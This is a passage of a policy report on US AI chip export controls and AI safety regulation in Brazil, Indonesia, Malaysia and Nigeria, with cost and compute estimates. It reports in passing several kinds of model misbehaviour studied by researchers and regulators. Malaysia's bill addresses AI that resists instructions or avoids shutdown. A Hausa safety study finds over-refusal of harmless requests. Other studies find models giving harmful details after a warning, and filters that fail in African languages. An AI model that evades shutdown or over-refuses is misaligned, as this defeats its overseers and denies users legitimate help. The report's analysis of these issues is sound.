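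The Senate's text bans some uses of AI as an "excessive risk", including social scoring by public authorities and autonomous weapons. It classifies others as high-risk, such as AI that helps select job applicants, admit university students or diagnose patients. Companies that develop or deploy high-risk systems would have to document them, test their reliability, reduce discriminatory bias and assess their effects on people's rights. A hospital that bought a diagnostic system would therefore have its own duties, in addition to the developer's.

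Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk would have to document their tests for foreseeable dangers. Companies would also have to report serious incidents. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, would coordinate existing regulators. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation.

Before the Senate vote, senators removed social media recommendation algorithms from the bill's high-risk list but kept a requirement that AI developers pay for copyrighted works used in training. The removal reduced the bill's reach over large platforms, but neither decision had much to do with the safety of language models.

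### Two years in the lower house

The lower house set up a special committee to examine the bill. In June 2026 the house's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* confirms that Ribeiro had not finished his report. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports that in July Congress put the vote off until after the October elections.

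By 1 October the bill had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). This makes the final text hard to predict, and the Senate's risk classes and duties could still change.

Other rules and bills overlap with Brazil's main AI bill. The electoral court restricts the use of AI in campaigns, and Startupi describes its requirements for 2026 as immediate and severe. In June a lower-house committee approved a bill on transparency, human review of automated decisions and audits for discrimination (TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026)). In August the science and technology committee backed one that would apply data protection rules to the data AI systems use (Gazeta Digital's *Comissão aprova regra sobre uso de dados por inteligência artificial*). Brazil may therefore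 adopt some AI requirements even if the main bill never passes.

### European law and American companies

The bill is structured much like the EU's AI Act, which also bans some uses, puts extra duties on high-risk systems and has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission proposed its law in April 2021, the year before the Brazilian commission began work. Brazil also followed Europe on data protection, with a 2018 law that resembles the EU's. The bill gives the coordinating role to an existing regulator, which fits the pattern Schwab and colleagues found across the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

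US access conditions do little to explain the Senate's text. Senators approved it about a month before the United States announced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has not asked Brazil for an AI safety law. The reported reasons for the delays in the lower house were domestic: an unfinished report, relations with the Senate and an election.

American influence on the bill is easier to find in contacts with companies. In September 2025, Ribeiro and the chair and vice-chair of the special committee joined an official delegation to San Francisco. A company hosted a dinner for the delegation, according to a consular cable from Brazil's foreign ministry (Itamaraty, 2025). In a written reply that November, OpenAI (2025) confirmed that it was following the bill and described its OpenAI for Countries programme, which includes discussing infrastructure and investment with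 governments.

An AI company could offer a data centre in return for a lighter law, and such a deal would be much less visible than a condition in an export licence. But the cable and OpenAI's reply show only that lawmakers and companies were in contact. To show that the companies changed the bill, researchers would need to compare the companies' requests with successive drafts of Ribeiro's report.

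### Models in public services

Brazil's public bodies are developing AI with local and foreign partners. INSPIRE, announced in October 2025, is a project by the management ministry and the Brazilian research centre CPQD to personalise digital public services (gov.br, 2025). It is unclear which models the project uses or whether anyone has tested them for safety. The government intends to use the Rio supercomputing project mainly to develop general and sector-specific large language models. Those models will need refusal training and tests in Portuguese whether the chips come from Huawei or Nvidia.

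Chinese companies are also winning government contracts, with cloud prices 40 percent lower, according to a C-Level Folha headline from November 2026. They began winning them before the US licence requirement could have had much effect, so price is a better explanation than the requirement. The contracts don't necessarily mean weak safeguards, since a ministry might run an American open-weight model on rented Chinese servers.

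Even before Brazil's Congress passes an AI law, public contracts could require safety tests and oblige suppliers to report failures. Such rules might fit in PL 846/2026, a Senate bill on AI governance in the public sector.

### Brazil's safety practice in late 2026

| Part of safety practice | In place? | Evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on developers and deployers | Partly | The electoral court has rules on AI, but the general bill was still in the lower house in October | Startupi; Senado Notícias |
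| A public body able to test models | Not at all | The AI plan includes a R$40 million centre, with no sign yet that it tests models | gov.br |
| Safeguards on models in use | Partly | Safeguards depend on the supplier, and public bodies buy from Chinese as well as American companies | C-Level Folha |
| Incident reporting | Partly | Companies must report serious breaches of personal data, but have no general duty to report AI incidents | General Data Protection Law |
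| Security of chips and model weights | Partly | US rules require monthly reports on chips for US-owned buyers, and ownership checks on data-centre customers | Queiroz |

The testing score would rise to "partly" if the planned centre turned out to be running tests. The safeguards score is the least certain, because nobody has published a count of the models that Brazilian public bodies use. Only the security score depends much on US export controls, and the measures behind that score were less than three weeks old in early December.

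### What one country can show about cause

The order of events in Brazil rules out some explanations.

| Date | Access to American chips and models | AI law in Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Brazilian buyers need no chip licence | The Senate passes PL 2338/2023 |
| January to May 2025 | The US government announces the AI Diffusion Rule, then decides not to enforce it | The bill awaits the lower house |
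| June and July 2026 | Two Anthropic models disappear for 19 days, while chip purchases remain free of licences | The lower house postpones its vote twice |
| October 2026 | Brazilian buyers still need no chip licence | The bill is still in the lower house |
| November 2026 | Brazilian-owned buyers need a licence | Deputies negotiate a competition bill for large platforms |

Brazil wrote a detailed AI safety bill even though no US condition required one, so a middle-income country can draft safety law without such conditions. The following two years also show that easy access to chips is not enough to get a bill passed.

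The case is much less useful for judging whether conditional access would work, because the United States never offered Brazil chips in return for safety duties. If the Bureau of Industry and Security had offered to double Brazil's chip allowance for passing PL 2338/2023, the lower house might have moved faster, or it might have rejected the bill as foreign interference.

The November rule could still affect the law. Deputies might weaken the bill to please Washington, or add rules on data-centre customers to show that Brazil takes diversion seriously. Chile is a useful comparison because its Congress has also been considering a risk-based AI bill and the country is not on the US list. If both countries' bills change in the same way during 2027, the licence requirement is probably not the reason.

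## Export controls and sovereign AI in Indonesia, compared with Malaysia

Indonesia and Malaysia joined Brazil on the US licensing list in November 2026, when neither had a general AI safety law. Malaysia has far more data-centre capacity, and since July 2025 it has required a permit to move American AI chips out of the country. It is therefore the clearest test of whether enforcing chip controls provides staff and records that a government can also use for AI safety. So far, it apparently hasn't. Malaysia is further along than Indonesia in planning safety rules, but the plans come from its digital ministry and make no obvious use of the trade ministry's work on chips.

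### Who pays for sovereign AI in Indonesia

A sovereign AI programme is a state-backed effort to own or control the chips, models or data that a country's AI runs on. Indonesia's government has mostly produced plans for one. The communications ministry's *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026) sets priorities up to 2029, including infrastructure, talent, research and ethics. An August 2025 draft proposed a sovereign AI fund under Danantara, the state investment agency, but it is unclear whether the fund has bought any AI chips. In February 2026 Danantara signed a framework agreement with the chip designer Arm, as Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat reported in *President Prabowo Witnesses Danantara–Arm Partnership to Accelerate Semiconductor Industry* (2026).

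Indonesia's government wants AI mainly for growth and for the president's priorities. The Star's *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) describes a draft regulation that would have ministries use AI in projects such as a $15 billion free-meal programme. The government believes its strategy could raise GDP by 12 percent by 2030, which seems very optimistic. But in July a deputy minister said Indonesia was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*).

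Indonesia's best-documented chip purchases are by the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. In April 2024, Indosat and Nvidia announced plans for a $200 million AI centre in Surakarta, Central Java. In July 2025, they launched an AI "centre of excellence" with the communications ministry and the American networking company Cisco. An Indosat subsidiary, Lintasarta, also rents out Nvidia chips under the name GPU Merdeka ("merdeka" means "independent"). The chips are American, and Qatar's Ooredoo and Hong Kong's CK Hutchison have jointly controlled Indosat since a merger in 2022.

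Indosat's Hong Kong connection could become a problem if it orders more chips. US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster point out, and the November 2026 rule restricts computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is in China. If CK Hutchison still shares control equally with a Qatari company, it is unclear whether Indosat has a Chinese parent under the rule.

### Sahabat-AI and its safety testing

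Sahabat-AI is a family of open-weight language models that Indosat and the Indonesian technology company GoTo launched in November 2024. The developers took versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 that the research programme AI Singapore had already adapted to Southeast Asian languages, and trained them further on Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese text. A larger 70-billion-parameter model, also built on Llama, followed in June 2025.

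This kind of work needs few chips. Suppose a team trains a 9-billion-parameter model on 50 billion more tokens of Indonesian text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 9 billion × 50 billion = 2.7 × 10^21 operations

64 H100s running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed would finish in about 30 hours. Even the 70-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits per parameter, takes up 35 gigabytes and fits on one H100. Only extremely strict export controls would stop Indonesians from adapting or running models like these.

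The published safety work is limited. In notes released with the first models, the developers warned that the models had not been aligned for safety and advised users to do their own safety training. The published scores were for language skills and exam questions. One test covered toxic text, but it measured whether a model could recognise abuse, and a model that does this well can still write abuse on request.

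Gemma 2 was one of the two models in the Singapore-led tests that found Malay answers that gave a warning and then harmful details, so the Indonesian versions should be tested in a similar way. If Indosat used the 699 prompts from that exercise in Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese, it would have 2,097 answers to grade. Grading them at two minutes each would take only about 70 hours, plus time for translation. A shortage of chips is therefore unlikely to explain missing safety tests.

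### Chinese customers in Jakarta

The best-documented case of a Chinese company using advanced American chips in Indonesia also involves Indosat. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought 32 Nvidia server racks for about $100 million and that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, would use them in a Jakarta data centre. The seller was Aivres, an American company partly owned by the Chinese server maker Inspur. Each rack holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304.

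The arrangement appears to have been legal, because the chips stayed in Indonesia and US rules did not yet cover remote access of this kind. Indosat's chief executive told the newspaper that the company followed the rules regardless of a customer's nationality. INF Tech said it complied with US export controls and did no military research.

The November 2026 rule changes this. A Blackwell chip in these racks has a TPP of about 40,000:

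2,304 × 40,000 ≈ 92 million TPP

That is nearly eight times the 12 million TPP at which the data centre needs a licence. If INF Tech still rents all the racks, Indosat has to get a licence or cut the supply to about 300 chips.

Running at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, the 2,304 chips could also perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 50 days. Indonesia does not require developers to report a training run of that size. The US rule may make the customer leave Jakarta, but an Indonesian regulator would not learn from it what the customer had trained there.

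The evidence about Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based cloud company, is more serious but less complete. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. In November the US government put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist. Megaspeed has denied evading export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

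The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) includes PT Megaspeed International among three blacklisted firms registered in Malaysia. "PT" is the usual abbreviation for an Indonesian limited company, so the firm is probably Indonesian. SemiAnalysis's trade figures suggest servers have been reaching China through both countries, but do not show who sold them.

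### Indonesia's unfinished AI rules

In early December 2026, Indonesia apparently still had no binding general rules on AI. Its main AI document was a 2023 ethics guideline that lists principles for companies to follow, such as transparency, but sets no penalties of its own. Torres, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes the country's current approach as "fragmented reliance on general digital statutes".

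Indonesia's government has been working on a two-part presidential regulation covering a national roadmap and AI ethics, and has repeatedly missed its own deadlines. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*, reported that the launch had slipped from 2025 to early 2026. On 27 July 2026 the communications ministry announced that drafting was complete, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Indonesia*. The text then needed the president's approval, and MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026) reported that a dedicated AI law would come later. In October the headline of Liputan6's *Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional* (2026) still described the government as preparing the rules.

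The January draft of the ethics regulation would apply to data providers, AI developers and companies that supply or operate AI systems, according to Mondaq. Kurniawan (2026) reports that officials promised human oversight and risk-based obligations for higher-risk uses. Penalties are a weak point. In September 2025 KORIKA, which helped with the drafting, urged caution on sanctions (VOI's *Komdigi Boosts Two AI Presidential Regulations*). An ethics rule without penalties might differ little in practice from the 2023 guideline.

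Existing laws still give the communications ministry some power. In January 2026 it blocked Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real people. Malaysia blocked it a day later. Both governments restored access within weeks, after xAI had tightened its restrictions on such images. This is a small example of middle-income countries using ordinary internet law to influence a foreign model's safeguards without any control over chips.

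No Indonesian law requires a general safety test before a company offers a model. Organisations have to report breaches of personal data, but a company whose model explains how to attack a bank has no general duty to report it. In November, the ministry was working with the national cyber agency on rules for attacks by AI agents (CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026)). These rules might eventually fill part of the gap.

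A parliamentary commission proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme on 17 November, the day after the United States announced its new chip rule (CNN Indonesia, *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR*, 2026). The timing is probably a coincidence, because the ministry had already promised a law in July. If foreign pressure is speeding up Indonesia's rules, it more likely comes from the country's bid to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, than from chip controls. Torres argues that credible AI governance is central to that bid. The Chamber represents American companies, which would like predictable rules but not necessarily demanding ones.

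### Export controls in the trade agreements

Both countries have also made promises about export controls in trade negotiations with the United States. In an agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia agreed to align with US export controls, including those that the United States adopts alone, and to keep its companies from undermining the controls by supplying what US companies are not allowed to supply.

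Indonesia's first commitment was looser. In a joint statement in July 2025, it promised to cooperate on export controls, investment security and preventing the evasion of customs duties. The full agreement the two governments signed in February 2026 also covers export controls.

These clauses cover controlled goods and who may receive them. They do not commit either country to test AI models, require models to refuse certain requests, or report AI incidents. The United States had a great deal of leverage in these talks because it was threatening both countries with high tariffs, and it could have asked for such commitments while giving up little. Instead, as with the chip licences, it asked for help preventing diversion.

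It is also uncertain how much the promises bind in practice. On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia was still negotiating with the United States over chips. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar would accept a condition that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States, but not conditions that stopped Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. These conditions concern chip factories rather than data centres, so they do not settle what Malaysia will do about Chinese cloud customers.

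### Malaysia's chip permit

Malaysia has much more to police than Indonesia. Companies have invested nearly $100 billion in its data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne, and the government has approved 117 projects. Gibson (2026), in *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight*, reports that Malaysia has about 40 percent of Southeast Asia's planned capacity, with more than 8,500 megawatts in the pipeline in the state of Johor alone. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, Johor could power:

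8,500,000 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 6 million H100s

The real number will be far lower than this figure, because many planned data centres never open and others do ordinary computing. But even a tenth of this figure would be 260 times the number of chips in Indosat's 32 racks.

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. It relied on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on Malaysia's list of controlled items. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if they know or reasonably suspect that such goods will be misused. The ministry said at the time that it was also considering adding AI chips to the list.

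The permit applies when chips leave Malaysia or pass through it, but not when a Malaysian data centre imports them. It also doesn't cover remote access. A company could bring 5,000 H100s into Johor and rent them all remotely to a laboratory in Shanghai without a Malaysian permit, because the chips stay in Malaysia. If it later shipped them to China without a permit, the trade ministry would have no list of the chips it had held.

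That weakness was obvious by 1 December 2026, when Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked how the United States expected Malaysia to enforce its rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips", and said Malaysia had asked Washington for a list. The permit had been in force for sixteen months, but according to The News International, regulators and customs officials still lacked complete records of Nvidia's data-centre customers.

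Trade categories often group AI servers with ordinary ones, as SemiAnalysis found, so customs officials might have to check invoices or open boxes to find out who imported AI servers. Nvidia and its server makers know far more than customs about where the chips went. Malaysia could have avoided this problem in 2025 by requiring importers to register each large shipment, and it could still do so without American help.

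### Whether chip oversight has reached Malaysia's AI bill

Malaysia's digital ministry is preparing an AI Governance Bill that would regulate developers and deployers of AI (The Star's *AI ecosystem to get new legal framework* (2026)). The minister, Gobind Singh Deo, expects to bring it to parliament in early 2027. High-risk systems would face stricter safety controls, testing and human oversight, according to The Star's *Gobind* (2026). The bill is also meant to deal with AI systems that act against human instructions or avoid shutdown, as Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti* reports. Few middle-income countries have proposed anything so close to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

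The bill would also set up AI incident reporting. Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026) says that the government would use the reports to find patterns of risk and improve safeguards, and that the government is also developing an AI Safety Institute to test systems and set standards. If both plans go ahead, Malaysia will have a testing body and a reporting system, both of which Brazil and Indonesia lack.

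There is little sign that the chip permit led to any of this. The government opened a National AI Office in December 2024, seven months before the permit began, and gave it the job of preparing AI legislation. Different ministries are also responsible for the legislation and the permit. Gobind says that incident reporting will use existing channels and involve the health ministry and the ministry for women and families, partly because of worries about children becoming attached to chatbots. His description does not include the trade ministry or customs.

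The skills do not overlap much either. Customs officers who check AI chip shipments need to recognise false invoices and trace shell companies, while testers at the AI Safety Institute need to be able to tell whether a model gives harmful instructions in Malay. Both organisations do need some technical staff who know how data centres work.

A register of chip importers would be more useful to a safety regulator. It could show which companies are able to train a large model or host one for millions of people, and the regulator could then ask those companies about testing and incidents. Malaysia does not have such a register yet, and the AI bill would have to give the institute access to it. The permit has therefore had little opportunity to help with safety. Still, sixteen months of experience suggests that anti-diversion duties do not build such capacity automatically.

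### Replies to the US listing

Malaysia first responded to the US listing by telling data centres to comply. On 18 November, Johari said the new rules would give investors clear direction, but also asked the United States to clarify its licensing requirements and how they apply to services for third parties (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). A day later, a deputy minister said the government would, with help from customs, review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026).

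The government had already opened an investigation into Megaspeed's local unit. But Johari said Malaysia had not received evidence of tenants re-exporting chips and could not "simply accuse" companies without shipping documents. After the blacklisting, Malaysia ordered operators across the 117 approved projects not to host, lease capacity to or do business with the seven blacklisted firms. The order places a real duty on data centres, but it covers only those seven companies and does not regulate what other customers do.

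Indonesia responded more slowly and more diplomatically than Malaysia. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, planned to agree on a common position among ministries, strengthen enforcement against the misuse of digital infrastructure, and ask the United States to clarify the rule. Hafid also said that the rule doesn't cover most AI services Indonesians use, which is correct for anyone using a chatbot on American servers.

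Hafid's second measure comes closest to AI safety. The ministry expects data centres to carry out "know your customer" and "know your customer's workload" checks, the second of which cover what the customer uses the computing power for. Workload checks could reveal local criminals whom the ownership checks in the US rule would miss.

The minister has only "urged" operators to do this, and there is no sign yet of a reporting duty, an inspector or a penalty. Operators also have good reasons not to monitor customers too closely, since hospitals and banks do not want operators reading their data. A workable rule might ask customers to declare large training runs and let operators check these declarations against electricity use and network traffic. If Indonesia wrote this into the presidential regulation, it would be the best evidence so far of a chip rule leading to safety practice.

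Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026) reports that on 1 December Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said he hoped to work with Singapore, Indonesia and other countries on exporting American AI securely. He said that only trusted partners would keep access to American technology and that national security came first. Indonesia could propose model testing as part of such a deal, but the US offer does not require it.

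Indonesian officials may not want safety rules that appear to come from Washington. In October, Hafid said that neither other countries nor technology companies should set the speed of Indonesia's AI development (Sudrajat, 2026, *Menkomdigi Ungkap Indonesia Harus Tentukan Kecepatan Pengembangan “AI” Secara Berdaulat*). Hafid also promised "predictable regulations" and mentioned extensive consultation with technology companies.

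### Safety practice in both countries in late 2026

The table uses the same standard as the one for Brazil, so a plan does not count until it is in operation.

| Part of safety practice | Indonesia | Malaysia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duties on developers and deployers | Partly: general internet and data laws apply, but the AI regulation is apparently unsigned | Partly: general internet and data laws apply, with an AI bill due in early 2027 | Torres; The Star |
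| A public body able to test models | Not at all: no sign of one in operation | Not at all: an AI Safety Institute is in development | Xinhua |
| Safeguards on models in use | Partly: they depend on the supplier, and the first Sahabat-AI models had no safety alignment | Partly: they depend on the supplier | Sahabat-AI model notes |
| Incident reporting | Partly: for breaches of personal data | Partly: for breaches of personal data, with AI incident reporting planned | National data protection laws; Xinhua |
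| Security of chips and model weights | Partly: US rules apply, and the ministry urges customer and workload checks | Partly: an export permit and a ban on dealing with seven firms, but no full record of importers | Antara News; The News International |

The two countries get the same score in every row, despite the huge difference in data-centre capacity. The scale is too coarse to show that Malaysia has done more about chip security and has more detailed plans for testing and incident reporting. Malaysia's testing score could rise in 2027 if the institute starts work. Indonesia's score for legal duties would probably stay at "partly" even if the president signed the regulation, unless the final text included penalties.

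The safeguards scores are as uncertain as Brazil's, and for the same reason. Later versions of Sahabat-AI may also have had safety training that the first ones lacked.

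## Computing access and AI safety in Nigeria, compared with Kenya

Nigerian companies can generally import American AI chips without the licence that Brazilian, Indonesian and Malaysian companies now need. Few do so, mainly because loans are expensive, the currency is weak and the electricity supply is unreliable. Nigeria's government has released a language model for Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, but apparently no test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. Kenya also has few AI chips, but in 2024 the United States invited it into an international network of testing bodies, and it has since helped test models in Kiswahili.

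### Nigeria's place in the chip rules

According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to five named countries and to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These groups are US lists of countries that raise national security concerns, raise missile technology concerns, and are under US arms embargoes, respectively. Nigeria and Kenya are in none of these groups; both are in Group B, which covers most US trading partners.

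The rules on Chinese-owned buyers and Chinese data-centre customers still apply in Nigeria, and the country could be added to the list if smugglers who had used Malaysia began shipping through Nigeria.

The AI Diffusion Rule put Nigeria and Kenya in its middle tier, which capped each country at 50,000 H100s under ordinary licences. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that many would need 70 megawatts, or 1.2 percent of the record output of Nigeria's grid (about 5,800 megawatts, in March 2025). That same month, the pan-African company Cassava Technologies proposed one of Africa's larger AI chip projects, which would put 12,000 Nvidia chips in Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt and Morocco over several years. Even if all of them had gone to Nigeria, they would have used less than a quarter of its cap.

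### Loans, currency and electricity

To estimate roughly which costs matter most, suppose a company borrows the full price of 64 H100s, enough for one copy of Kimi K3, at $25,000 each. The table spreads the chips' cost over four years and uses approximate 2025 interest rates and electricity prices.

| First-year cost | Lagos | Nairobi | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
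| Interest, at 27, 15 and 8 percent | $432,000 | $240,000 | $128,000 |
| Electricity, at 14, 17 and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour | $110,000 | $133,000 | $63,000 |
| Total | $942,000 | $773,000 | $591,000 |

The company in Lagos pays about $350,000 more than the one in the United States, and nearly nine-tenths of the difference is interest. Part of Nigeria's interest rate compensates lenders for inflation, so the real gap is smaller. The electricity figure is optimistic because it assumes the grid always works, but the grid collapsed about a dozen times in 2024. If the company used only diesel generators, at an assumed 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power would cost $275,000 a year.

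The naira's fall against the dollar has made imported chips more expensive in Nigeria. A dollar cost about 460 naira before the government let the currency float in June 2023, and about 1,450 in late 2025. The price of a $25,000 chip therefore rose from about 11.5 million naira to about 36 million, while most Nigerian customers still pay in naira.

Renting chips avoids the loan but still requires dollars. Nigerian banks largely stopped international payments on naira cards in 2022 and 2023. When they resumed in 2025, one large bank set a limit of $1,000 a quarter. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, $1,000 rents one H100 for two weeks, or the 64 chips for Kimi K3 for about five hours. Companies with dollar accounts can spend more, but a student or a new start-up often has only a card.

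Lagos has several commercial data centres, including one that the telecom company MTN opened in July 2025, with cloud services priced in naira. Most of this capacity is for ordinary computing, and no reliable public count of AI chips in the country seems to exist. In 2025, the three largest US cloud companies had full cloud regions in South Africa but none in Nigeria or Kenya.

Kenya has a steadier currency than Nigeria and gets about 90 percent of its electricity from renewable sources, but these advantages have not brought in many chips. In May 2024, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion geothermal-powered data centre in Kenya, but it had not opened by the end of 2025. Export licences do little to explain the shortage in either country, since neither has been subject to an enforced national licence requirement.

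### The national strategy and N-ATLaS

About 120 experts met in April 2024 to draft Nigeria's national AI strategy, and the government published a draft that August. The strategy's five pillars include computing infrastructure, responsible development and governance. It sets aims for the government but does not bind companies.

The best-known result of the government's AI work is N-ATLaS, a set of speech and language models. According to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025), the government partnered with Awarri, a Lagos start-up, in September 2024 to build the language model. They released it a year later. According to the model's official documentation, Awarri Technologies' *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the company fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3 on about 392 million tokens of English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

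That took very little computing power:

6 × 8 billion × 392 million ≈ 1.9 × 10^19 operations

One H100 running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed could process the data once in about 13 hours, for around $40. Awarri must have spent far more on collecting, translating and checking the text. Chip rules would have had almost no effect on this project, and even Nigeria's shortage of money for chips need not have delayed it long.

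N-ATLaS is much better at Nigerian languages than the model it came from. *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), an independent evaluation, compared it with the version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions. Average scores on tasks such as translation and reading comprehension rose from 28.9 to 44.1 in Hausa, from 27.7 to 38.7 in Igbo and from 24.4 to 38.4 in Yoruba. Even the best of these scores is well below the model's 62.8 in English.

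The evaluators could not tell whether Awarri had started from the instruction-following version of Meta's model or from the "base" version, which Meta had trained only to continue text. The difference affected their comparison, but it also matters for safety because only the instruction-following version had been trained to refuse some harmful requests.

The documentation reports no refusal or jailbreak tests. Awarri removed toxic content from the training data but lists training on human feedback, a common way to teach refusals, as future work. Human reviewers' "bias/fairness" ratings are the closest thing to a safety result, at 4.01 out of 5 for Igbo, 2.23 for Yoruba and 1.11 for Hausa. Lower scores are presumably worse, since the documentation lists bias as a known limitation. The Hausa figures come from 140 evaluations, and the six ratings average 3.59, not the documented 3.98, so reviewers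 may not have rated every answer on every measure.

### Safety research in Nigerian languages

Researchers in African universities and abroad have published more on safety in these languages than the Nigerian government has. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor et al., 2026) tested Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B on 500 harmful requests in Hausa. By the paper's measure, the model refused all of them. But an AI grader rated 96 percent of the answers as low quality, and the model often failed to engage with the request at all, so it seemed safe mainly because its Hausa was so poor.

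This is a reason to worry about N-ATLaS. If a model's weak Hausa was accidentally protecting users, improving its Hausa removes that protection, and developers have to replace it with deliberate training. Nobody appears to have tested N-ATLaS for this, and Llama may behave differently from Qwen.

Lemofouet and colleagues also show that the training is hard to get right. They trained the Qwen model on 10,000 examples of good answers, of which people had corrected 3,000 and a machine had translated the rest. The share of its answers to harmful requests that were in at least passable Hausa rose to 45 percent, but the model now refused 24.5 percent of harmless requests, up from 9.6 percent. A second stage of training on pairs of better and worse answers cut these false refusals to 11 percent, but the model's Hausa got worse again. The researchers had also dropped privacy violations from the training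 data as less relevant to Hausa speakers, which is strange because Nigeria has a data protection law.

For *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to help write about 2,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, including Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Swahili. The prompts draw on local situations such as ethnic tensions and disputes over health care, and three native speakers labelled each one as safe or unsafe. Nearly half of the specialised safety filters they tested scored 53 percent or less at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones, when guessing would score about 50. A Nigerian company that adds an off-the-shelf filter to its chatbot may therefore get almost no protection in Hausa.

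The researchers also trained small filters that did about as well as models up to 30 times larger, which suits a country with few chips. The AfriGuard test has 996 prompts in each of Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, and N-ATLaS could probably answer all of them in a few hours on one H100. Paying native speakers to check the answers would be the main expense.

### Nigeria's AI bill

Nigeria's main AI proposal is part of the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, which mostly deals with electronic contracts, signatures and public services. The bill would also sort AI systems into four or five categories with different requirements, and it would apply to providers based abroad. Senator Shuaib Salisu, chair of the Senate's technology committee, said in July 2026 that the bill was in its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance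 Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). It apparently had not become law by early December.

The likely enforcer is NITDA, the government's technology agency. A draft under discussion in January 2026 reportedly required yearly impact assessments for high-risk systems, with fines of up to 10 million naira (about $7,000) or 2 percent of a company's Nigerian revenue. NITDA would have a conflict of interest in assessing N-ATLaS, because the model's documentation credits it as a co-author, so another body should probably test the model.

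Salisu said lawmakers had amended the bill in 2026 to match the UN Convention against Cybercrime. He did not describe US chip policy as a factor. His account fits the argument that AI laws come from domestic politics and foreign legal models.

In an opinion piece republished in allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026), Godwin Agaba Ochube argues that the Data Protection Act of 2023 governs data but largely does not cover what AI systems do with it. This is mostly right, although the act gives people some protection against important decisions made entirely by machines. It also requires organisations to report serious data breaches to the Nigeria Data Protection Commission within 72 hours. Nigeria's regulators can be tough on foreign technology companies. In July 2024 the competition and consumer regulator fined Meta $220 million, partly over its handling of Nigerians' data.

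### Terms from suppliers and donors

Nigerian customers of US cloud and model companies must accept usage policies that generally ban activities such as writing malware or developing weapons. Meta attached a similar policy to Llama 3, which also covers models built from it. These terms address AI safety more directly than any of the chip rules. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who breaks them, but Meta cannot see what people do with a downloaded model.

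Some support is free. In 2024 the Nigerian government and Google offered ten start-ups 10 million naira each, along with cloud credits. The Gates Foundation has backed a Nigerian centre for expanding AI use in health, education and agriculture, with up to $7.5 million over three years. The announcements focus on skills and useful applications, but the full agreements do not seem to be public and could include testing or reporting duties.

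Chinese support has gone more into infrastructure. In 2018 Nigeria agreed to a $328 million Chinese loan for a government network, with Huawei as the contractor. The loan predates modern chatbots, and there is no sign that it included AI safety terms. DeepSeek's open-weight models, which are relatively popular in Africa, also come without such terms.

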